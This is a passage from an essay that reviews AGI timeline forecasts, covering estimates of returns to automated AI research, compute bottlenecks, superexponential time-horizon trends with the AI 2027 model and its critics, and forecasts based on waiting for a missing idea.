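| 0.8 | 1.15 | 6.9 months | 40 months |

A λ of 1.2 is above the usual limit, but whether progress speeds up or slows down depends only on the ratio of λ to β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, progress would also accelerate, though more gently.

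At *r* = 1.2 the formula gives infinite progress after about 15 months, which is impossible. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind note that friction slows real systems long before such a point, so their growth follows an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows at what point AI research would slow down.

The fading case still matters for the date of AGI. Software efficiency now doubles every six months, and at that pace ten doublings take five years. If the doubling time jumps to two months and *r* = 0.8, ten doublings take a little over three years, and the pace takes more than two years to fall back to one doubling every six months. Late acceleration therefore requires a large jump in research labour before AGI, but it does not require *r* to be above 1. The value of *r* determines how long the effects last.

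### Estimates of *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* while people still do the research. When software and research effort both grow at steady rates, *r* is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. Eth and Davidson collected central estimates of 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for reinforcement learning, 1.1 for linear programming, 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems and 0.8 for computer chess. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives a central estimate of about 1.9 for language models. Davidson and Houlden's later estimate for computer vision was 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

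Most of these are above 1, but nearly all the ranges include values below it. The estimates also measure effort poorly. Ho and Whitfill counted published papers on language processing, which leaves out ideas from elsewhere. For instance, language models depend on residual connections, a technique that owes a lot to work on computer vision.

Eth and Davidson's best guess for *r* was 1 to 4 when they included gains in capability as well as efficiency. They lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 because in their scenario the stock of computers stops growing. They gave a 30% to 60% chance that progress would keep accelerating if AI automated all the research, hardware stayed constant and society did not intervene.

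*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a central estimate of 1.07, which is even closer to the threshold. 49% of its simulation runs produce a self-sustaining acceleration, though the paper warns against reading this as a probability. Most of the uncertainty comes from how fast AI is getting cheaper to run at a given level of performance. The share of runs that accelerate this way rises from zero in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, and including it could only lower the overall share.

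### The shortage of computing power

The main objection to a software-driven explosion is that extra researchers are of limited use if they have to wait for computers. An AI company tests ideas by training models, and a million extra AI researchers would not give it any more chips for training. The strength of this objection depends on how far extra thinking can replace experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power in AI research, meaning how easily one can replace the other. They looked at how the mix of staff and computers at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed between 2014 and 2024 as computing became cheaper relative to wages. If the elasticity is above 1, labour can replace computing power well enough for an intelligence explosion to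 be possible. If it is below 1, a fixed stock of computers eventually holds research back however much labour there is.

Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58 when they counted raw computing power, and about zero when they counted experiments close to the size of the leading models. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments. It is not possible to tell from the data which version is right, because there are only 27 yearly observations and Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used nine times as much computing power as its final training runs. The assumption weakens the second result most, because it forces the number of large experiments to be constant.

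Ho and Whitfill tried a case in between. They estimated that about two-thirds of research spending goes on computing power. In a standard production model, that makes research effort proportional to the cube root of labour when the number of computers is fixed. A thousand times more labour then produces only ten times more research effort, and *r* falls by two-thirds. All their estimates of *r* drop below 1, including the one for language models, which falls to about 0.6.

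In this middle case, the shortage of compute weakens the case for an explosion much more than the case for late acceleration. A tenfold increase in research effort could still make software progress several times faster before the gains faded. The acceleration mostly disappears only if labour and experiments are close to perfect complements.

Eth and Davidson reply that AI research could get more from each chip. Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more of them. AI researchers could also catch bugs before a run starts, choose experiments more carefully and stop them as soon as the answer is clear. Some improvements, such as better prompts and tools, need little computing power. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of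 its compute.

The first reply works only if useful experiments stay the same size. If better algorithms go into larger models, and researchers have to test ideas on models nearly that large, experiments grow as fast as efficiency does and the company can run no more of them than before. Eth and Davidson accept that if the leading model were the size of a hypothetical GPT-12, researchers might learn little from tests on a model the size of GPT-3. They also concede that past researchers may have found easy improvements at each new scale of computing, which a company with fixed hardware could not do. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how well results from small models carry over to large ones.

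Training time is a weaker obstacle. Progress has to wait while each new model trains, but a company can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten the runs. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. Davidson estimated that retraining would make the path from automated research to superhuman AI one to three times as long.

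Assuming a fixed stock of computers is a simplification. Companies will probably keep buying chips, and better AI brings in revenue to pay for them. A slowdown in chip production around 2030 would make the objection stronger, so how much AI can speed up progress by automating research depends partly on when it does so.

### How much of the research AI can take over

Everything above requires *f* to get close to 1. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Patel (2026) argues that AI research is unusually easy to automate because researchers can score so much of it. They can measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel accepts that current AI is worse than people at most jobs, but thinks that skill at AI research alone would be enough. Improvements in learning methods tend to spread to other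 tasks. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation.

A critic, Cindy Wu, replied that choosing measures an AI cannot game is most of the work of building AGI and depends on good data. Patel answered by citing a study, done with the Princeton student Jerry Han, of models' initial training on text. In that study, better data explained more of the progress since 2019 than better architectures did, and the data improved mainly because machine-learning researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate it artificially. If so, automated researchers could do that work too. Ho and Whitfill draw nearly the opposite lesson, that an explosion could be less likely if data drives most software progress. Patel's finding helps the late-acceleration case only if AI can keep producing better data without new information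 from outside.

Cunningham and colleagues describe another way that automated research could fall short of an explosion in progress. AI may speed up the parts of research that are easy to check, such as making code run faster, while other parts stay at a human pace. If a piece of code already runs at half its theoretical maximum, AI can at most double its speed. This would produce a spurt of progress that ends when the easy parts run out. A forecaster who saw only the spurt could mistake it for the start of the explosion.

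### What an ordinary year tells a late-acceleration forecaster

On this view, how much an ordinary year counts as evidence depends on how much research AI was doing at the time. Whitfill and colleagues attribute about 46% of growth in the time horizon to software and the rest to more computing power. If AI does 20% of software research, it can shorten a seven-month doubling time to 6.3 months at best. Kwa and colleagues' margin of error, about 5.5 to 7.9 months, is too wide to detect that change reliably. If AI does 80%, software progress could be up to five times as fast and the doubling time could fall to about 2.5 months. An ordinary year at that stage would be strong evidence that something other than human labour holds research back.

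Today's pace is therefore weak evidence of when AGI will arrive while AI's share of the research is small. That share is much stronger evidence, as are *r* and labour uplift, which is how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it. A forecaster who expects late acceleration can reasonably move their AGI date by years on news about automation, even if the benchmark trend has not changed.

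Early in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. In November, Patel predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that it would arrive by 2030. Patel's main reasons were AI's rapid progress in fields with checkable answers and signs that AI was already speeding up AI research, including METR's assessment of research at Anthropic.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil

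In November 2026, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project discussed whether automated AI research will speed up progress late (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). According to Patel, Erdil saw around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo saw a chance above 50%. Erdil himself put the chance at 10% to 20% over the next three years.

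Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. He thinks progress would then probably accelerate a lot, and present weaknesses, such as the huge amount of data AI needs to learn, would disappear fairly quickly. Erdil doubts that AI could keep speeding up its own development for long with a fixed pool of computers and data. An explosion in progress would require AI to keep finding improvements through many tenfold gains, perhaps fitting ten years of progress into six months, and Erdil does not think the evidence justifies much confidence in that.

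Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. If Erdil adopted Kokotajlo's probability for the explosion and changed nothing else, that median would fall to before 2029, at least for cognitive work. Their disagreement about how far software can improve itself is therefore enough to move the date by more than a decade. The same charts have not resolved it because it concerns something that has not happened yet.

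The gap used to be much wider. In *AI Timelines*, a discussion from November 2023, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that could do 99% of remote jobs was four years away, in 2027, and Erdil's was 40 years away, in 2063. In 2025 Erdil told Patel that AGI would take another three decades. The three targets differ, so the dates are not strictly comparable, but Erdil has clearly moved a long way and Kokotajlo hardly at all. If 2027 ends without AI that can automate AI research, Kokotajlo will have to revise his forecast, while Erdil will have little reason to revise his.

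### Testing the view before the loop starts

Forecasters can assess whether AI is speeding up its own development enough before AI research is fully automated. Cunningham and colleagues calculated how large this effect must be to sustain an acceleration without more staff or chips. They found that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index must make AI research at least 15% more productive. A doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points, which at roughly 15% a point doubles research productivity, just enough to produce the next doubling in the same time. Their rough estimate of the actual figure since the launch of coding agents is 9% a point, so a doubling of efficiency raises productivity by only about half and the acceleration would fade. They add that the figure has been rising.

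The threshold assumes that *r* is 1. If *r* is 0.5, the threshold is about 31%, and if *r* is 2, it is about 8%, which AI has already passed. Eth and Davidson's range for *r* includes both values, so the calculation is more useful for showing what to measure than for deciding whether the loop has started.

AI companies have much of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between staff and different uses of computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Companies already release some of this data. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The figure indicates how quickly the company is adopting AI labour, but not how much that labour achieves.

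Ho and Whitfill would rather run experiments. A company could give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measure how much less they discover with smaller ones. It could also test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, which is directly relevant to the dispute over compute. But few organisations could run a test at the frontier, because it would need as much computing power as training a frontier model.

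Even good measurements would describe the loop only near its start. Economists developed the growth model for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, whereas an explosion would multiply research labour by thousands. The value of *r* must also fall eventually, because there is a limit to what a fixed set of computers can do. An *r* of 1.2 today would make an explosion more likely, but it wouldn't show how far the explosion would go.

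The compute objection is easier to test early, by comparing labour uplift with the pace of progress. Suppose AI makes researchers four times as productive. If labour is all that matters, software progress also runs four times as fast, and a seven-month doubling time for the horizon falls to about three months. In Ho and Whitfill's middle case, software progress runs 1.6 times as fast and the doubling time falls to 5.5 months. If experiments are the only constraint, the doubling time stays at seven months. A three-month doubling time would stand out on METR's chart. But 5.5 months would be at the edge of Kwa and colleagues' margin of error, so even with a fourfold uplift, the middle case might be hard to tell from no acceleration.

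## Forecasts in which each step takes less time than the last

Some forecasters expect the time-horizon trend to steepen even if AI contributes nothing to AI research. They expect superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

Kokotajlo made this case in 2025 in response to METR's chart. If an AI almost always succeeded at tasks that take professionals ten years, it would be only four doublings away from 160-year tasks, but at seven months per doubling, reaching them would take more than two years. Kokotajlo finds it hard to believe that such an AI would need years of further development to do the longer tasks. An AI that fails at tasks beyond a certain length must lack some skill they require, and Kokotajlo expects that there will eventually be no such skills left to learn. Going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks takes far fewer new skills than going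 from six-minute tasks to one-hour tasks. If AI picks up skills at a constant rate, later doublings should therefore come faster.

### The arithmetic of shrinking doublings

Suppose the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes *d* times as long as the one before. The time needed for *n* doublings is

*T* × (1 − *dⁿ*) / (1 − *d*)

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, *d* is 0.9 and the formula becomes 10*T*(1 − 0.9ⁿ). As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so even an unlimited number of doublings takes only 10*T*. If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

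The table starts from a 16-hour horizon and a four-month doubling, as in the earlier examples.

| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 7 doublings (about one work year) | 14 doublings (about 130 work years) | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant) | 28 months | 56 months | never |
| 0.95 | 24 months | 41 months | 80 months |
| 0.92 | 22 months | 34 months | 50 months |
| 0.90 | 21 months | 31 months | 40 months |
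| 0.85 | 18 months | 24 months | 27 months |

Steepening brings far targets forward by more than near ones. With a *d* of 0.9, a forecaster who thinks a one-year horizon is enough for AGI would expect it seven months sooner than on a steady trend. One who thinks AGI needs a horizon of a century or more would expect it about two years sooner.

The present level has little effect on these forecasts. If the starting horizon is set ten times too high, a constant four-month trend reaches its target 13 months later than forecast. With a shrinkage factor *d* of 0.9, the one-year target slips by less than six months, and the date of an infinite horizon doesn't change. The present pace matters much more, because every date scales with it. If the first doubling takes five months instead of four, the wait for an infinite horizon grows from 40 months to 50. The shrinkage factor matters most and is the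 hardest to observe. Raising *d* from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the wait for an infinite horizon.

One year of steady progress is therefore weak evidence against this kind of forecast. After 12 months, the constant trend gives three doublings and the steepening one (*d* = 0.9) gives 3.4, which makes its horizon about 30% longer. That difference is well within the error bars on a horizon, which have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, according to METR's (2026) note on the limits of the method. After 24 months, the steepening trend is 2.7 doublings ahead and its horizon is more than six times as long, a difference that measurements could detect.

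### The AI 2027 model and its critics

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, brought the idea of shrinking doubling times to a wide audience. A supporting model forecast the arrival of the superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can, much faster and more cheaply. One of the model's two methods extended METR's trend from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Lifland gave a 45% weight to superexponential growth, 45% to exponential growth and 10% to growth that slows down. In the superexponential case, the first doubling took about 4.5 months and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before, so the horizon became infinite within 45 months. The model also added a speed-up from automated research.

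In June 2025 titotal, a blogger and computational physicist, published a long critique. One of its main objections was that the starting time horizon has too little effect on the forecast. If the first doubling takes the same time and later doublings shorten at the same rate, a model that starts from a horizon of a nanosecond reaches an infinite horizon on the same day as one that starts from 15 minutes. Another critic, Peter Johnson, ran the superexponential cases with starting horizons from 15 milliseconds to four hours and got almost the same dates. Those starting points are about 20 doublings apart, which would take seven and a half years at a constant 4.5 months per doubling.

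titotal also asked what could cause the last doublings. On the model's median settings, the horizon goes from 1,000 work years to 10,000 in about five weeks, before any help from automation. No company could add much computing power, data or staff in that time.

The AI Futures Project replied in December 2025, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. On the starting point, it argued that how easy a doubling is depends on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also assume a slower starting pace, which shifts the whole curve later. In the four-month example with *d* at 0.9, an AI with a horizon a thousand times shorter than today's would take about 11 months to double it the first time and about six years to reach today's level.

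That is a coherent answer to the nanosecond example, but it doesn't remove the insensitivity in practice, because forecasters observe the pace directly. If METR's tasks turned out to overstate AI's ability tenfold, the measured doubling time would still be four months, and a forecaster who kept the same *d* would get the same end date.

The team did concede several mistakes in its reply. One was a bug in how the model calculated the speed-up from automation, and fixing it delayed the median by nine months. All the corrections together moved Lifland's median for this method from August 2027 to November 2029. The team still thought it should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%.

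### What the past data support

Jacob Hilton, who works at the research organisation ARC, argued in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform* (2025) that the measurements give almost no support for extrapolating a steepening trend, and thought it unreasonable to put even 5% on such a fit. METR's trend had been steeper over the latest year than over the latest five, but Hilton thought the cause was probably temporary. Companies had just begun to use reinforcement learning on reasoning models and could multiply their spending on it quickly from a low base. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as the rest of training, spending on it can grow only as fast as the total budget, and the trend should fall back towards its five-year slope.

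A new technique could bring another spurt, but the shape of one spurt doesn't show how often spurts come. Hilton instead suggests matching the period of data to the length of the forecast, using the last year's slope to predict one year ahead and the last five years' slope to predict five. Hilton still expects superexponential growth eventually, once AI speeds up AI research.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) tested this with a statistical model that estimates the ability of each AI and the difficulty of each task together. Four shapes of trend fitted the revised test suite about equally well. On the exponential trend, AIs would reach a one-month horizon in September 2028 and a 125-year horizon in July 2032. On a quadratic trend, in which growth speeds up, they would reach the first in November 2027 and the second in December 2029, which is ten months and 31 months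 earlier. A third shape gave dates between these, while the fourth levelled off and almost never reached either target. The paper also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, but the data barely changed the starting guess about that date.

Running the formula backwards gives a rough check on *d*. Time horizons doubled about 15 times in just over seven years, from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 17.4 hours for the best model in April 2026. If the doubling time is now four months and had always been, those doublings would have taken five years. With a *d* of 0.95 they would have taken nearly eight years, with 0.92 about ten, and with 0.9 almost thirteen. The whole record therefore fits a mild acceleration better than the AI 2027 model, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. But it fits equally well with a single change of pace in 2024, when the doubling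 time fell from seven months to four. The AI Futures Project also gives less weight to the earliest models, because METR measured them on a different kind of task.

Lifland agreed with most of what Hilton said about the data, but replied that the model included superexponential growth for conceptual reasons and that the measurements did little to distinguish it from exponential growth. The case for superexponential growth therefore depends mainly on those conceptual reasons.

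### Whether AGI has an infinite horizon

The first reason is almost a matter of definition. METR measures tasks by how long they take people. An AI that is at least as good as people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, because there is no length at which it starts to fail. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI ever arrives, growth must first have become faster than exponential. Kwa and colleagues made the same point when they introduced the time horizon.

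*Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* says that this argument partly begs the question. If superintelligence requires an infinite horizon and the trend is exponential, one could equally conclude that the present path doesn't lead to superintelligence. The argument also gives no reason to expect AGI sooner. Someone who thought a 2,000-hour horizon was enough would, if they accepted the argument, have to add the time it takes to get from 2,000 hours to infinity.

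The horizon might also stay finite. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* points out that a long task has many steps, and any chance of a fatal error at each step adds up. If an AI has a constant chance *e* of ruining its work in each hour, then for small *e*

50% horizon ≈ 0.69 / *e*

A 16-hour horizon corresponds to an error rate of about 4% an hour, and a 2,000-hour horizon to about 0.035%. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon. If developers keep halving it at regular intervals, the horizon grows exponentially but never becomes infinite.

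The AI Futures Project answers that AI is being compared with people, who also make mistakes. The AI gets more time and computing power for longer tasks, so one that plans and corrects itself better than people might succeed at least 80% of the time on tasks of any length. The team considers an extremely long but finite horizon possible but less likely.

The time horizon becomes hard to interpret for very long tasks, because it counts only successful human attempts. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and most mathematicians who tried never succeeded. An AI that solved half of all such problems would have a horizon of seven years, but it might already be better than any person. After a discussion of cases like this, Kokotajlo put less weight on the argument from infinity and more on the argument about skills.

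Even if the horizon does become infinite one day, the argument from infinity doesn't show when the steepening would start.

### Whether longer tasks get easier to reach

The timing has to come from the argument about skills. The AI Futures Project divides skills into specialised knowledge, which matters most for short tasks, and long-horizon agency, which covers planning, splitting up work and noticing mistakes. Long projects use the agency skills repeatedly, so improving them should help with tasks of many lengths at once.

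Lifland estimated *d* from personal experience of coding. Comparing the step from one hour to four hours with the step from one week to four weeks implied a *d* of about 0.93. Comparing the step from one week to four weeks with the step from one year to four years implied about 0.7. By these estimates, the steepening should become substantial when horizons reach weeks to months. A year of progress at the usual pace is therefore little evidence against the argument until then, but would be strong evidence afterwards. Lifland calls the estimates weak evidence, but little other evidence is available.

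Intuitions about people may not carry over to AI. Employers use week-long trials to hire for jobs that last years, because people who do well in the trial usually do well in the job. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* notes that AI can already pass many such trials without being able to do the jobs. It still describes inherent steepening as plausible, especially inside AI companies, where few projects last much more than a year. titotal adds that tutorials and examples are plentiful for short tasks and scarce for long ones, which matters more for AI than for people because AI learns from huge amounts of data.

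METR's tasks show little sign of the effect so far. In Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis, each doubling beyond 30 minutes was about as hard as the last. Lifland expects the change at tasks that take weeks or months, and most of METR's tasks are shorter than that.

Hilton also doubted that any set of skills lets people do projects of arbitrary length. A project of ten million human-years could be harder than ten projects of one million each, because somebody has to combine the results. Hilton also had a theoretical reason to expect exponential growth. When a task is twice as long, an AI in training gets feedback half as often, so learning it should take about twice the training inputs. The horizon should therefore grow exponentially if training inputs do.

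Hilton has since become less sure because of AI's progress in mathematics. The AI researcher Noam Brown observed that AI had moved in yearly steps from problems that take an expert five seconds to problems that take one minute, ten minutes and 100 minutes. Assuming that this time would keep growing tenfold each year, Brown expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, in perhaps 2028. AI solved one by the autumn of 2026. Hilton wrote that a careful study confirming this break in the trend would be substantial evidence against the argument for exponential growth.

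No such study exists yet. Famous solutions are a biased sample because people hear much more about the problems AI solved than about those it failed to solve, and a time horizon requires a steady success rate. Epoch AI's index for mathematics had not accelerated over the same period, though Hilton would not necessarily expect accelerating growth in time horizons to appear in that index.

### From time horizons to coding uplift

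The AI Futures Project kept the steepening in its next model, released in December 2025, with a median *d* of 0.92. In this model, *d* applies to the effective compute needed for each doubling, so the calendar dates also depend on how fast compute and algorithms improve. Although the model also includes automated research, METR says that changing *d* alone can move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. METR accepts that there is a good argument for eventual superexponential growth, but says there is little data on its shape.

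Readers who tried the model found the same. When one set *d* to 1, which removes the steepening, the model forecast the Automated Coder for 2042. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* describes a run in which the same change moved the forecast for superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. With settings chosen to produce a fast 2027 scenario, raising *d* from 0.85 to 1 moved that forecast from December 2027 to November 2034.

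In August 2026 the team added two other ways to estimate how far away the Automated Coder is. Lifland and colleagues listed disagreement over superexponential growth as one of the main weaknesses of relying on time horizons. One new method uses AI companies' revenue, and the other uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers at those companies write software with AI than without it. The team prefers coding uplift.

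A simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1, the gain over working without AI, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, the gain doubling every five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. On these estimates, the gain takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, to rise from 1 to 19, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the wait would fall only from 21 months to 18, because the target is just about four doublings away. The present uplift affects the forecast much more than the present time horizon did. The wait would be 44 months if uplift is now 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, and 13 months if it is 4, the average in an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff.

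All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which surprised and somewhat encouraged the team. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose many of the inputs. Still, companies can already measure present uplift, while nobody can yet measure how much harder a 160-year task is than a ten-year one.

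## The case that AGI waits for an idea not yet found

The forecasts described so far assume that developers can reach AGI by improving the methods they already have. On the missing-idea view, those methods will keep producing better scores but still fall short, because AGI depends on a discovery that nobody has made. That discovery could come next year or in 40 years, and benchmark charts are little help in predicting when.

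### What might be missing

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 debate with fellow researcher Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that a strong mind needs a number of algorithmic ideas, and that people have found only a few of them. Evolution found them, on this view, through an enormous search, with feedback on how whole organisms fared over whole lives. As evidence that AI lacks the rest, Benson-Tilsen says that it does badly on truly new problems and needs far more data than a person to learn the same thing.

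Benson-Tilsen cares most about the ability to have an idea "originarily", arriving at it oneself instead of copying it. Children mostly work out the concept of a chair on their own and attach the word afterwards, while language models get the concept from what people have written. An originary idea can be one that others have already had, but every new idea is originary. Training on more text may not help models gain this ability, because mathematicians and scientists publish their results and leave out nearly all the false starts.

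Demski, who put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 60%, accepted most of these weaknesses but thought ordinary research could fix them. In a competition called the BabyLM Challenge, for example, researchers trained models to GPT-2's level on roughly as much text as a person learns from, which suggests that the need for huge amounts of data is not fundamental. Benson-Tilsen replied that GPT-2's level is much worse than today's. Much of their disagreement is about how big the missing ideas are. Demski pointed out that AI companies changed their methods substantially in 2022, when they added training on human feedback, and again in 2024, when they began training models to reason. Benson-Tilsen thinks the missing ideas are much bigger than those, the kind that most researchers never have and a genius might have several times.

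Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, expects a single discovery. *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) describes it as a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that large language models (LLMs) lack. Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, which consists of about 100 million similar units. The cortex starts out knowing almost nothing and can learn vision, language and physics, yet its design is compact enough to fit in the genome. LLMs get most of their ability from imitating human text, which works quickly but may not lead far beyond what people already know. Children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language, but Byrnes doubts that an LLM trained on no grammatical text would do the same.

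Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks AI still lacks an understanding of the physical world. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun considers LLMs a dead end and left Meta to build "world models" at a startup, AMI Labs. World models are systems that learn to predict the consequences of actions. In October 2026, LeCun told an audience in Seoul that a teenager can learn to drive in a few hours, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere, according to *“AI教父”杨立昆* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (iFeng). LeCun accepts that LLMs are very good at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but says most of the real world is much harder to predict than language.

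Most of this evidence consists of things AI cannot do yet, which Demski warned are easy to mistake for things present methods can never do. The cortex is better evidence because it proves that a much more efficient way of learning exists, but AGI may not need it, just as aircraft did not need flapping wings.

### Soon or late

People who think an idea is missing disagree about when someone will find it. In January 2025, LeCun predicted that something better would replace the present approach in about three to five years. The same year, Byrnes guessed that the next approach would arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", or between 2030 and 2050. Benson-Tilsen thinks the timing is hard to predict and so spreads probability over a long period, but firmly estimates a less than 4% chance that the work OpenAI and similar companies are doing will produce AGI by 2030.

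Byrnes forecasts a long wait followed by very rapid progress. Once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, Byrnes expects it to need no more than about 30 person-years of further research to become superintelligent. It would go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in two years at most. Training it might take a thousandth of the computing power used to train GPT-4, so a small group could do it. The pace of LLM progress at the time would make no difference.

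### Waiting at a constant rate

The simplest model of waiting for a discovery gives it the same hazard rate, *h*, every year. The chance of still waiting after *t* years is (1 − *h*)ᵗ, so

median wait = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − *h*)

At 5% a year this gives 13.5 years. The table assumes that AGI follows soon after the discovery.

| Chance per year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
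| 0.8% | 4% | 8% | 86 years |
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 34 years |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 14 years |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 7 years |
| 17% | 61% | 84% | 4 years |

The top row roughly matches Benson-Tilsen's limit for the companies' current work, and the bottom row matches Demski's 60%.

If the chance of finding the missing idea is the same every year, the expected wait doesn't shrink as years pass without it. At the end of 2026, a forecaster who puts that chance at 5% a year has a median date of mid-2040. If ten years pass without the discovery, the median wait is still 13.5 years, so the date has moved to mid-2050. Each such year makes the date one year later, however fast benchmark scores rise. By contrast, a steady-progress forecaster who sees ten years of good progress should expect AGI to be ten years closer.

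Benson-Tilsen asked Demski whether the forecast of AGI by 2030 was based on a constant chance each year, like drawing a winning ball from an urn. Demski said it was not, because the yearly chance should fall sharply once growth in computing slows around 2030. Reaching 2030 without dramatic results would also be evidence against present methods, which would lower the chance further.

The wait for AGI depends heavily on how many ideas are missing. If one idea is missing and has a 5% chance of being found each year, the median wait is 14 years. If three such ideas are missing and researchers can look for all of them at once, the median rises to 31 years, and the chance of finding all three within five years is only about 1%. If researchers must find each idea before looking for the next, the median is about 52 years. Early AGI is therefore much more likely if AGI needs only Byrnes's single core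 than if it needs Benson-Tilsen's set of ideas, even if each idea is equally hard to find.

On this view, the present pace of progress matters only if it changes *h*. It might, because success with LLMs attracts money and researchers to the field, and a company with large data centres can test a new idea at scale as soon as it appears. Doubling *h* from 5% to 10% would halve the median wait. AI can also help with the search. Benson-Tilsen agrees it can speed up the relevant research, but probably not by much more than a factor of two, because finding such ideas takes deep familiarity with a problem and a long struggle. Byrnes puts LLMs in the same category as search engines and programming libraries.

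### Estimating the rate from past failures

None of this determines *h*. One way to estimate it is a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the 18th century. If something has failed to happen in *n* trials, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it happens in the next trial is

1 / (*n* + 2)

AI became a research field at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. After 70 years without AGI, the chance for the next year is 1 in 72, or 1.4%. Another ten years without it would lower the yearly chance to 1 in 82. The chance of success within the next *m* years is *m* / (*n* + 1 + *m*), which is 12% for ten years and 50% for 71. This is almost the same as the Lindy's Law formula that Scott Alexander applied to the benchmark trend. Here the formula is applied to the absence of AGI, so a longer history lowers the chance that AGI will arrive soon.

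Laplace's rule fails badly at the beginning. In 1956 it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year. With months as the trials instead of years, the chance for that first year would have been 92%. Tom Davidson addressed this in a 2021 report on what he called semi-informative priors, which use a few basic facts about AI research and deliberately ignore how capable AI seems. Davidson replaced the 2 in Laplace's formula with a number that reflects how hard the goal is:

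chance in the next year = 1 / (*n* + 1/*f*)

Here *f* is the chance of success in the first year of trying. Davidson estimated it from how often researchers reach other ambitious goals and how long famous mathematical conjectures stay unproved. Davidson considered values from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 plausible, and favoured 1 in 300. After 70 years without success, that gives a chance of 1 in 370, or about 0.3%, for the next year.

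Davidson also tried counting research effort or computing power instead of years. This raises the estimate, because both have grown so fast that a large share of all work on AI is recent. Under a rule like Laplace's, for example, the median wait is roughly the time it takes to repeat all the effort so far, which is about 70 years if effort stays constant but seven if total effort doubles every seven years. Davidson's overall estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%.

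Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) uses Lindy's Law to estimate how long a new idea would take to arrive. LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus usually say that AI research went wrong with the transformer and LLMs. Researchers invented the transformer nine years ago, so the law suggests a median wait of about nine years for another idea as important, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. Modern deep learning is about 16 years old, so an idea as important as that has a 25% chance of coming within about five years. For an idea as basic as neural networks, which date from the 1950s, the median wait is about 70 years. Alexander thinks AGI will not need an idea that basic, because the brain is a neural network.

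The estimates for the next year therefore run from about 0.3% (Davidson's formula with years as trials) to 10% (Lindy's Law applied to the transformer). The choice of comparison accounts for nearly all of that range. Alexander's list of landmarks also relies on hindsight, since it includes only ideas that led to today's systems. Still, Alexander's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks AGI must be far away because an idea is missing. A 25% chance within three to five years is not small, and people who expect LLMs to be enough often forecast AGI in the same years.

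### How often technologies jump

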